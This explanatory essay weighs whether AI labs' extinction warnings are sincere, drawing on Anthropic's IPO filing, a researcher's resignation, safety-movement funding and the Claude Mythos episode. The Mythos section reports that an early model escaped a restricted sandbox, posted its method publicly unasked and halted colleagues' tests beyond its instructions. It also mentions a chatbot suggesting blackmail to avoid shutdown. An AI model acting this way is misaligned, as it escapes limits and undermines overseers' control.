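The best evidence for the critics in The Information's article is a television commercial that Anthropic ran during the World Cup. It opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones, and stressed the need to ask "hard questions" about AI. Michael Serazio found mostly themes of empowerment and efficiency in the commercials he studied, but Anthropic paid to show a gloomy one to a huge audience. Presumably it thought that looking worried would help its brand. That doesn't show that the advertisement did help, and asking hard questions is a much milder message than warning of a 10% chance of extinction.

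### What Anthropic told the people buying its shares

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the prospectus back to the railway manias. The seller of a share knows far more about the business than the buyer. To narrow that gap, the law requires the company to list its risks. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a serious danger the company knew about and left out, but the company takes little legal risk by listing one that never happens.

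Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to mention extinction even if nobody at the company wanted to advertise it. They had another reason after September, when Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, made his estimate of the danger public. The State of AI pointed out beforehand that if the filing played down the danger, one of Anthropic's own staff would be on record contradicting it.

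The requirement doesn't fully explain the document. By Mills's count, Anthropic used 69,800 words on risk factors, while Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 and Meta 15,600. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 pages to Anthropic's 93. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in a filing. But Quantinuum's total shows that a company can write a long risk section without posing a threat to humanity, so length alone is a poor measure of alarm.

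Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers lacked adequate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. The sentence does not specify who is concerned or give a probability, although Amodei has given one elsewhere. In its introduction, by contrast, the company writes about faster economic growth and cures for major diseases.

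Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks the danger of extinction is real, was disappointed by the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and concludes that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This fits poorly with the claim that the warnings benefit the company financially. If fear raised the share price, the company would have an obvious reason to stress the danger in the document that sells the shares, but it was vaguer there than its chief executive is in interviews. A critic could reply that buyers had already heard the interviews.

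Anthropic also treated its own warnings as a business risk. In its IPO filing, it said that its executives' statements and public positions had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might draw more. This could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble over staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A month earlier, President Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic nevertheless said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

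These passages show that warnings can hurt a company, but not that the harm outweighs the money they bring in, because a risk section is meant to list harms. Some of the trouble also had other causes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company ruled out some uses of its models, such as fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. That dispute was about a contract and would probably have happened even if Amodei had never mentioned extinction.

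In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst described safety as central to Anthropic's brand, but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would delay its products. The company admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

Buyers had all this information when they bought the shares. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17% above what the first buyers had paid. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) says they bought "anyway", which seems right, because the warning didn't deter them and nothing about the sale suggests that it attracted them.

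### Did the warnings matter more at the start?

Someone who believes warnings help labs raise money could accept most of this evidence but object that it comes from the wrong years. By 2026 Anthropic had billions of dollars in sales that investors could judge it by. A new lab has no sales, so its value depends almost entirely on what people believe about the future, and a warning can influence those beliefs much more.

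Huamani recounts that seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they wanted a lab that put safety first. Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. The lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to found the Future of Life Institute because he feared catastrophe from AI. Concern about the danger did help to raise money in this case, but Tallinn was already worried and did not need to be persuaded that AI could be powerful. He was backing people who shared his worry, not investing because a warning had led him to expect a profit.

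The sums were also small by later standards. In May 2023, when Amodei signed the extinction statement, Anthropic raised $450 million, 1.5% of what it raised in February 2026. But early money can matter more than its size suggests, because a lab that fails to get it never reaches the later rounds. Raising the first few hundred million dollars may have depended on a shared fear of AI, even if raising the next hundred billion did not.

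Warnings probably helped even more with hiring. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obvious reason to join the lab that claims to take this risk most seriously, which helps a start-up that cannot always outbid Google. That advantage may also be fading. In the summer of 2026, Amodei worried that high pay was attracting new staff who cared more about money than the mission, according to *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 about investors losing patience with his prophecies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company, which built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, is now losing allies who helped to make it.

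## Do the people who give the warnings believe them?

Critics who say executives warn of extinction to gain money or influence have not produced a private message in which an executive admits it. Both sides therefore argue from indirect evidence, mainly about where the fear came from and what people have given up because of it.

### A fear older than the labs

The summary that introduces Ball's essay calls the destruction of humanity by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", but the dates don't support that. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, wrote about a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the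 last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building one soon, but in 1998 he wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry into a full argument, first in papers and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both recommended the book when neither was running an AI lab, before they co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

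David Krueger relied on this history when he told Canadian parliamentarians that the warnings were not a publicity stunt. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, he described the executives as desperate because they are "a few years away from building something they are scared of". He said they would like someone to defuse the race but don't believe anyone can. He also listed as motives "the desire to make tons of money" and, in some cases, a wish to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

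The fear of AI extinction predates the labs, so they did not invent it. That doesn't show that their leaders share it, because a company can exploit an old fear as easily as a new one.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are more useful witnesses, since they did much of the research behind today's models and have no frontier lab to finance. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton had long thought AI with general abilities was decades away, and that he said when he left Google in 2023 that he was lowering this estimate. Bengio also began to warn about extinction late in a long career. He has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, which depends on donors who share his concern, so he has some interest in being believed. But if two leading scientists could come to fear the technology without having a lab to finance, some executives could have come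 to fear it too.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by 2030, and he denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

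Coxon also wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but carry on because they believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". *I Agree With Jacob*, a programmer's blog post (paddo, 2026), quotes this and Coxon's suggestion that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

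The researcher's accusation was narrower than many readers assumed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also described "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped people justify pushing ahead.

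Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and that it was unclear whether the company was on course to find one. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

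Hubinger's reply is better evidence of sincerity than a general warning would be. A few weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, he wrote that the company did not know how to prevent AI from killing everyone. A marketer might well say that his company's product could kill everyone, but he would then want to say that the company knew how to prevent it.

Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If they were warning people mainly to raise money, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but The Information reported that Amodei refused to adopt a more optimistic message at a closed meeting, which is consistent with Coxon's claim.

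In a CNN interview five days after the resignation, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. A day earlier he had published an essay in favour of slowing down, but he wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that the two men agree about the danger but disagree about who should control the technology, and that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

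We can infer little about Coxon's motives from his careful publicity. Some critics took it as a sign of bad faith, but an honest man who thinks everyone may die would also want a large audience. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. The newspaper's article appeared 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes, by paddo's count.

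### Six weeks, four months or three years?

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Three years was the total for the two jobs, but the wording is easy to misread. Fortune ran the Associated Press report, Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, under a headline that said he had worked at Anthropic for three years.

Other people understated how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge, citing a post by Ed Zitron, wrote that he had reportedly been there for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained about claims of this kind in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote that he had seen "lies" about Coxon's time at Anthropic and suspected that they came from an inaccurate profile written by AI. He did not name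 Zitron, and he attributed the wider attack on Coxon's character to people "apparently on the right".

Marcus said that Coxon had worked at the two labs for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, but not how long he had been at Anthropic. Coxon himself gave the figure of four months in his interview with Axios. That fits his statement that he left two months before his first shares would have vested (become his to keep), since Anthropic's staff wait six months for that. However, paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most.

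Coxon's own figure of four months is the best available, so six weeks is probably much too short. But four months is still a short time to get to know a company, so Zitron's readers had reason to discount what Coxon said about Anthropic, though less reason to discount what he said about OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two years. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked at Anthropic and did not need Coxon to tell them what their colleagues believed.

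### What it costs to leave

Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." By the dates he gave, his first shares would have vested in early November, days before Anthropic went public. He hasn't said how many he gave up. Anthropic's value rose by about 80% between the spring and its first day of trading, so even a small grant would have gained a lot.

Forlini thinks giving up the Anthropic shares protects him from the charge of preaching restraint while waiting for a fortune. It protects him only in part, because he still owns shares in OpenAI. If talk of extinction raises the value of every lab, as some critics believe, he may profit from his own posts.

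Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, and he kept the shares. His refusal is just as telling, because he made it when he thought he would lose them.

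Others gave up less when they left. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever left at about the same time and started a lab, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Hinton was 75 when he resigned from Google and had little career left to lose. Coxon has said he is leaving the industry. He may write independent commentary or work for an auditor, and Gizmodo reasonably supposes he now has more choices than he had a week before he quit.

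### From even odds to 80%

Bayes' rule shows how much an act should change our opinion of a speaker's sincerity. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the act = odds before × P(act if sincere) / P(act if cynical)

Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a speaker believes the warning. Suppose also that 60% of sincere executives would give a public warning, and so would 60% of cynical ones, because both know that it attracts attention. The ratio of those two rates is 1, so hearing the warning leaves the chance at 50%. A warning that requires no sacrifice from the speaker can't help us tell sincere speakers from cynical ones, however moving it is.

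Now suppose that 4% of sincere researchers would resign and give up valuable shares, but only 1% of cynical ones would, perhaps in the hope of becoming famous. Such a resignation is four times as likely from a sincere researcher, so it raises the odds of sincerity from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance.

All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. Someone who starts with a 20% chance of sincerity ends at 50% after the same resignation. Coxon's OpenAI shares and sudden fame might reduce the ratio from 4 to 2, in which case someone who started at 50% would end at only 67%. The calculation applies only to the person who resigns. It doesn't directly apply to Amodei, who has kept his job and his shares, although Coxon's testimony about what executives say in private is relevant to him.

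### Newport's dilemma

The most common argument against the executives' sincerity is that they keep building AI. Marcus asked why people who saw an existential risk were "working on this at all", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Zitron relies on the same argument when he demands that executives stop calling themselves scared unless they want to shut down their services.

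In 2026, Newport accused the labs of "doom trolling" and argued that they are acting wrongly whether or not they believe their warnings. If they believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, he argued, the only moral response is to stop at once and use all their resources to stop the other labs. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few large shareholders, which he considers just as monstrous. He wants them to behave like ordinary companies, which explain what a product is good for and promise that it won't cause a catastrophe.

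This is a moral argument against the labs that applies whether or not their leaders are sincere, so it can't show on its own that they are insincere. To get from "they haven't stopped" to "they don't believe it", a critic must assume that people do what their beliefs require, yet many people smoke even though they believe that cigarettes kill. An executive may likewise believe in a 10% risk of extinction and also want the money and the glory, which is roughly how Krueger described the labs' leaders.

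A company that believed its work was dangerous could not honestly make the promise of safety that Newport proposes. If he is right that labs can build useful products without moving towards disaster, they should do so, but the promise would be meaningful only after they changed what they build.

### "If we don't do it, somebody else will"

The labs respond that the danger would remain if one company withdrew, because less careful companies would carry on. Stanciuc calls this a trap in which everyone seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes they can stop it alone.

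The defence depends on whether extinction is less likely with a careful lab in the race than without it. Suppose the chance is 20% if the lab leaves and 18% if it stays. Staying then saves 160 million lives in expectation (2% of eight billion), so someone who believed these figures would have a powerful reason to keep working. But a new competitor also makes the other labs hurry. If the lab's presence instead raises the chance to 22%, staying causes 160 million more deaths in expectation. Nobody can measure a difference of two percentage points in the probability of something that has never happened, and the people who have to estimate it stand to become very rich if they conclude that they should stay.

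The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic gives some reason for doubt. Each began as the careful alternative to an existing lab, so people who feared an AI race have twice added a competitor to it.

Safety researchers who want a halt also reject the claim that nobody can stop the race. Krueger told the parliamentarians that the executives' fatalism was "the mistake". Training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and he argued that governments could slow everyone down at once by controlling access to them. If a treaty is possible, an executive who believes the warnings should work for one, and he could do so without first leaving the race. Amodei's call to slow down is a step in that direction.

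In October 2026 Bengio directed the argument at employees in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. An employee can make a smaller version of the labs' defence by saying that if the careful people leave, only careless ones will remain. Hubinger can reasonably say this, since his job is to find out whether models are dangerous. The defence would have been much weaker coming from Coxon, whose work made models more capable. But safety researchers may also help a lab look responsible and recruit the people who build its models, and Hubinger would have to weigh that against the good he does.

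Bengio's advice is very poor advertising for the labs. If their safety-minded staff followed it, the companies would lose researchers they need and much of their claim to be responsible.

### How sincere people can be wrong together

Marcus grants that there is "good reason to believe" that people at some of the labs have these fears. He still thinks the idea of extinction by 2030 is absurd, and doubts that they know much about the world beyond their technical work. These views are consistent, because sincerity is only indirect evidence that a belief is true.

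The indirect evidence would be strong if many experts had reached the same view independently. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, which is odds of 1:9. Suppose also that an expert is 1.5 times as likely to say the risk is serious if it is than if it isn't. Agreement from ten independent experts would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the chance to 87%. But if all ten took the view from the same book and checked nothing themselves, they would count as one expert, and the chance would rise only to 14%. The real case lies somewhere between the two, since researchers do argue with what they read.

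Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to such a group before he joined a lab. Goertzel, an AI researcher who is trying to build machines with human-level general intelligence, connects him with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often ranks the risk of AI catastrophe among its top priorities. Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology, in 2021, and reportedly received a scholarship for work on the long-term future in 2022, though Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip". A fellowship and a grant are weak evidence of what Coxon believed, but the general pattern of people joining labs because they are already worried about AI is real. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the movement, has for years advised such people to take jobs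 at the labs and change them from within.

Anthropic's staff are sincere when they say AI is dangerous, and many of them said so before they joined. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears are sincere, calling them "heartfelt". That people who already fear AI choose to work at the labs counts against the claim that they give the warnings to raise money, but it also makes the agreement among lab staff weaker evidence that AI is dangerous.

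*Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) offers a different explanation, that life inside the labs produces the belief. Hamiel describes Coxon as "huffing the fumes". If Goertzel is right that Coxon already had his fears when he arrived, this can't fully explain them, though frightened colleagues could have strengthened them.

Experts may also exaggerate the importance of what they study. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Philip Tetlock's forecasting research to claim that specialists consistently overestimate the risks from their own field. This applies to Hinton and Bengio as much as to anyone at Anthropic. But a specialist may also be the first to notice a real danger, so this tendency is a reason to lower an expert's estimate rather than ignore it.

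People also tend to believe what suits them. It would suit most AI researchers to believe their work is safe, so their fear is not obviously wishful thinking. The second half of Anthropic's creed, that the company must build the technology because nobody else will do it responsibly, is more convenient because it makes a very well-paid job seem like a duty. An outsider might therefore trust the staff more when they say AI is dangerous than when they say they are the right people to build it.

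### Who pays for the warnings?

Outside the labs, many organisations that warn about extinction depend on a few rich donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over the past decade. It names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype as the most influential. Both were early investors in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

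Some of the money now pays for popular videos. The institute has funded 30 projects that make material about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million on one video it paid another channel to make.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks this money has manufactured much of the alarm. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reviews a documentary that presents Tristan Harris as a moderate between the frightened and the enthusiastic. She points out that his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She describes "a well-oiled machine" behind the panic and quotes another critic who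 considers the believers a market.

Weiss-Blatt is right that viewers should have known about the grant. A grant to coordinate messages is good evidence that some of the agreement the public hears is organised, but weak evidence that the speakers are pretending, since donors usually look for people who already agree with them. Her own reporting includes a counterexample, Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area. It has none of this funding, and its members hold some of the most extreme views in the movement. One co-founder stayed in a homeless shelter for four months after he moved to the city.

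The donors' shares in Anthropic create a more serious conflict. At the company's market value after its first day of trading, a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.75 billion, more than Marcus estimates the whole movement has raised. But Tallinn was paying for warnings about AI years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have started in order to raise its share price. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, also called in 2023 for a pause that could have delayed Anthropic's stronger models.

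Popular attention is a simpler reason to exaggerate than raising money. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told a meeting of fellow creators about one of his that had flopped. It described an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

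The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta and OpenAI have backed political campaign groups that call the safety movement "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress. Zitron had blamed Altman's own rhetoric for the attack on Altman's home, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of the doomers. If OpenAI's leaders think that fear of extinction sells their product, it is odd that they finance groups that attack the people warning about it.

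Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but he said many of them risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. If donors' shares in Anthropic do influence the groups they fund, the more likely effect seems to be that the groups keep warning about AI in general but go easy on Anthropic.

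## What does the case of Claude Mythos show?

Nobody can yet check the warnings about superintelligence, but in April 2026 Anthropic issued a warning about a model that already existed. It announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into computers. Critics replied within a day that Anthropic was exaggerating. By December, tests and events had settled much of the dispute.

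### GPT-2 in 2019

Some of Anthropic's founders had taken part in a similar decision seven years earlier, when they worked at OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had built a copy.

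Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treats this as the start of a routine, "scare, hype, release". He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all went on to Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month later and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July, which fits his argument, but nobody has shown that the fuss over GPT-2 attracted the money.

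In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz agrees that GPT-2 was harmless but thinks OpenAI was reasonable to be cautious, because it did not know what it had built. He thinks Mythos is different because Anthropic could name the harm it feared. The harms OpenAI feared in 2019 did arrive, but with later and much stronger models.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company claimed that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. It also predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

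Eleven partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Their task was to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The warning was therefore also a product launch, aimed at about 50 organisations, including some of the richest companies in the world.

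As evidence, Anthropic described three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Together, they let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

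For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the finding in April.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model was less alarming than the announcement. The company concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low" and noted that its safety policy had not required it to withhold Mythos. Publishing this would be odd for a company that wanted to frighten people, although few people read a document of more than 240 pages.

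Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to hold the model back. In his April essay, Zitron cited figures showing that Anthropic's service for businesses had worked 98.95% of the time over the previous 90 days, which means it failed for about 23 hours. He blamed a shortage of computing power. A company with that shortage might not have been able to offer an expensive new model to everyone anyway. Zitron did not use this to explain the decision about Mythos, but it would have been a better argument than the one he made.

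### "We were played"

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had not published enough evidence for its claims. She had a good point at the time, because the company claimed thousands of vulnerabilities but gave technical details of only a few, so outsiders could not tell how many of the rest were real or serious. Anthropic had a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but readers still had to take its word. Simon Willison, a software developer, was willing to do so in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

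Gary Marcus gave more specific objections the day after the announcement, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the test had been much easier than a real attack, that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He still accepted that the demonstration was a reason to get technical defences and regulation in order.

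His first objection is correct about one of Anthropic's tests, in which Mythos had to attack part of the Firefox browser without the sandbox, a barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Anthropic disclosed this, and also that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. An outside tester found that Mythos could not discover any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. But the objection does not apply to the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux, because those were in software that people really use.

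The second objection is harder to assess. Marcus conceded that the smaller models had worked on a simplified version of the task. Much of the difficulty in finding a flaw is knowing where to look among millions of lines of code, so a model that recognises a flaw in a short passage might never have found it alone. The security researcher Bruce Schneier also said that many smaller models are just as capable, according to the summary of his interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*. His own words were more careful. He said that people believed in an "amazing step change" when the evidence so far suggested "that it might not be".

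### Twenty-two steps out of thirty-two

Independent evidence on the third objection came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise of that difficulty before April 2025.

The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

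Marcus could call the rise from 16 steps to 22 incremental, and Anthropic could call the first complete takeover a leap. Both descriptions can be right, because small gains at each step add up over a long attack. Suppose that a model has the same chance q of getting through each step and has to get through all n of them. Then:

P(complete attack) = qⁿ

If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, it completes a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. If that chance rises to 96%, it completes the attack about 27% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and these per-step rates are invented, but they show how a modestly better model can be much more useful to an attacker.

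The test conditions limit what the result can show. The AI Security Institute told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos made only ten attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the office computers before it reached the machinery.

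### Did Mythos break out of its container?

Zitron accused Anthropic of dishonestly suggesting in the system card that a model had "broken containment and sent a message", when in fact someone had instructed it to do so and it "did not actually break out of any container".

He is right about the instruction. In the test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a secured computer and to send a message to the researcher in charge. Anthropic was open about this, describing the incident in the passage's heading as a "requested sandbox escape".

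If Anthropic's account is accurate, Zitron is wrong about the container. The secured computer was supposed to reach only a small number of online services, but Mythos got around that limit, gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher. Anthropic added in a footnote that this was not a full escape. The secured computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and Mythos showed no ability to reach them, so it could not have run independently of the company. Zitron may have had this footnote in mind, but it does not support his claim that the model had nothing to break out of.

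He also left out that, after sending the message, the model posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked, apparently to show that it had succeeded. The instruction to escape does not explain this. Anthropic found other reckless acts by early versions, such as shutting down every colleague's tests when a researcher had asked it to stop only one. The company concluded that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by means people did not want, and was not pursuing a hidden goal, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

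### Three days on sale

On June 9, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model anyone could use. Anthropic had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, the software passed high-risk questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

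Marcus took the release as proof that the April warning had been for show. The timing does look convenient, because Anthropic (2026) had confidentially filed for its share sale eight days earlier. But the company had already said in the April announcement that its "eventual goal" was to let customers use models of this class once it had suitable safeguards. The release roughly followed that plan, though it came sooner than many people expected, and the version with fewer safeguards stayed restricted.

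The US government then took Fable off the market. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on June 11 that its researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next day the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, three days after Fable went on sale.

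Anthropic now argued that people were overrating the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Marcus and Schneier had made a similar argument about Mythos, although Anthropic's comparison concerned a few flaws and a model with safeguards. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and badly wanted its product back, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

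The government lifted the ban on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counted 18 days without the model. Anthropic was then selling at a rate of $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion every 18 days. It must have lost far less than that, because customers could still use its older models. But the new safeguards also block harmless requests more often during routine programming, which is a lasting drawback.

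Anthropic may have helped bring this on itself by describing Mythos as dangerous. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that investors should have expected intervention in anything powerful enough to scare people. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests the government was reacting to what the models could do as well as to Anthropic's publicity.

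### Did the announcement raise Anthropic's price?

Marcus wrote that Anthropic's valuation "leapt up" after the Mythos scare. The valuation more than doubled between February and late spring, but sales grew even faster. Sales of Mythos can explain little of that growth, since only about 50 organisations could use it and Anthropic was giving them free credits. Its fame may have helped sell other Claude models, or persuaded investors that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, but Marcus gives no evidence of either.

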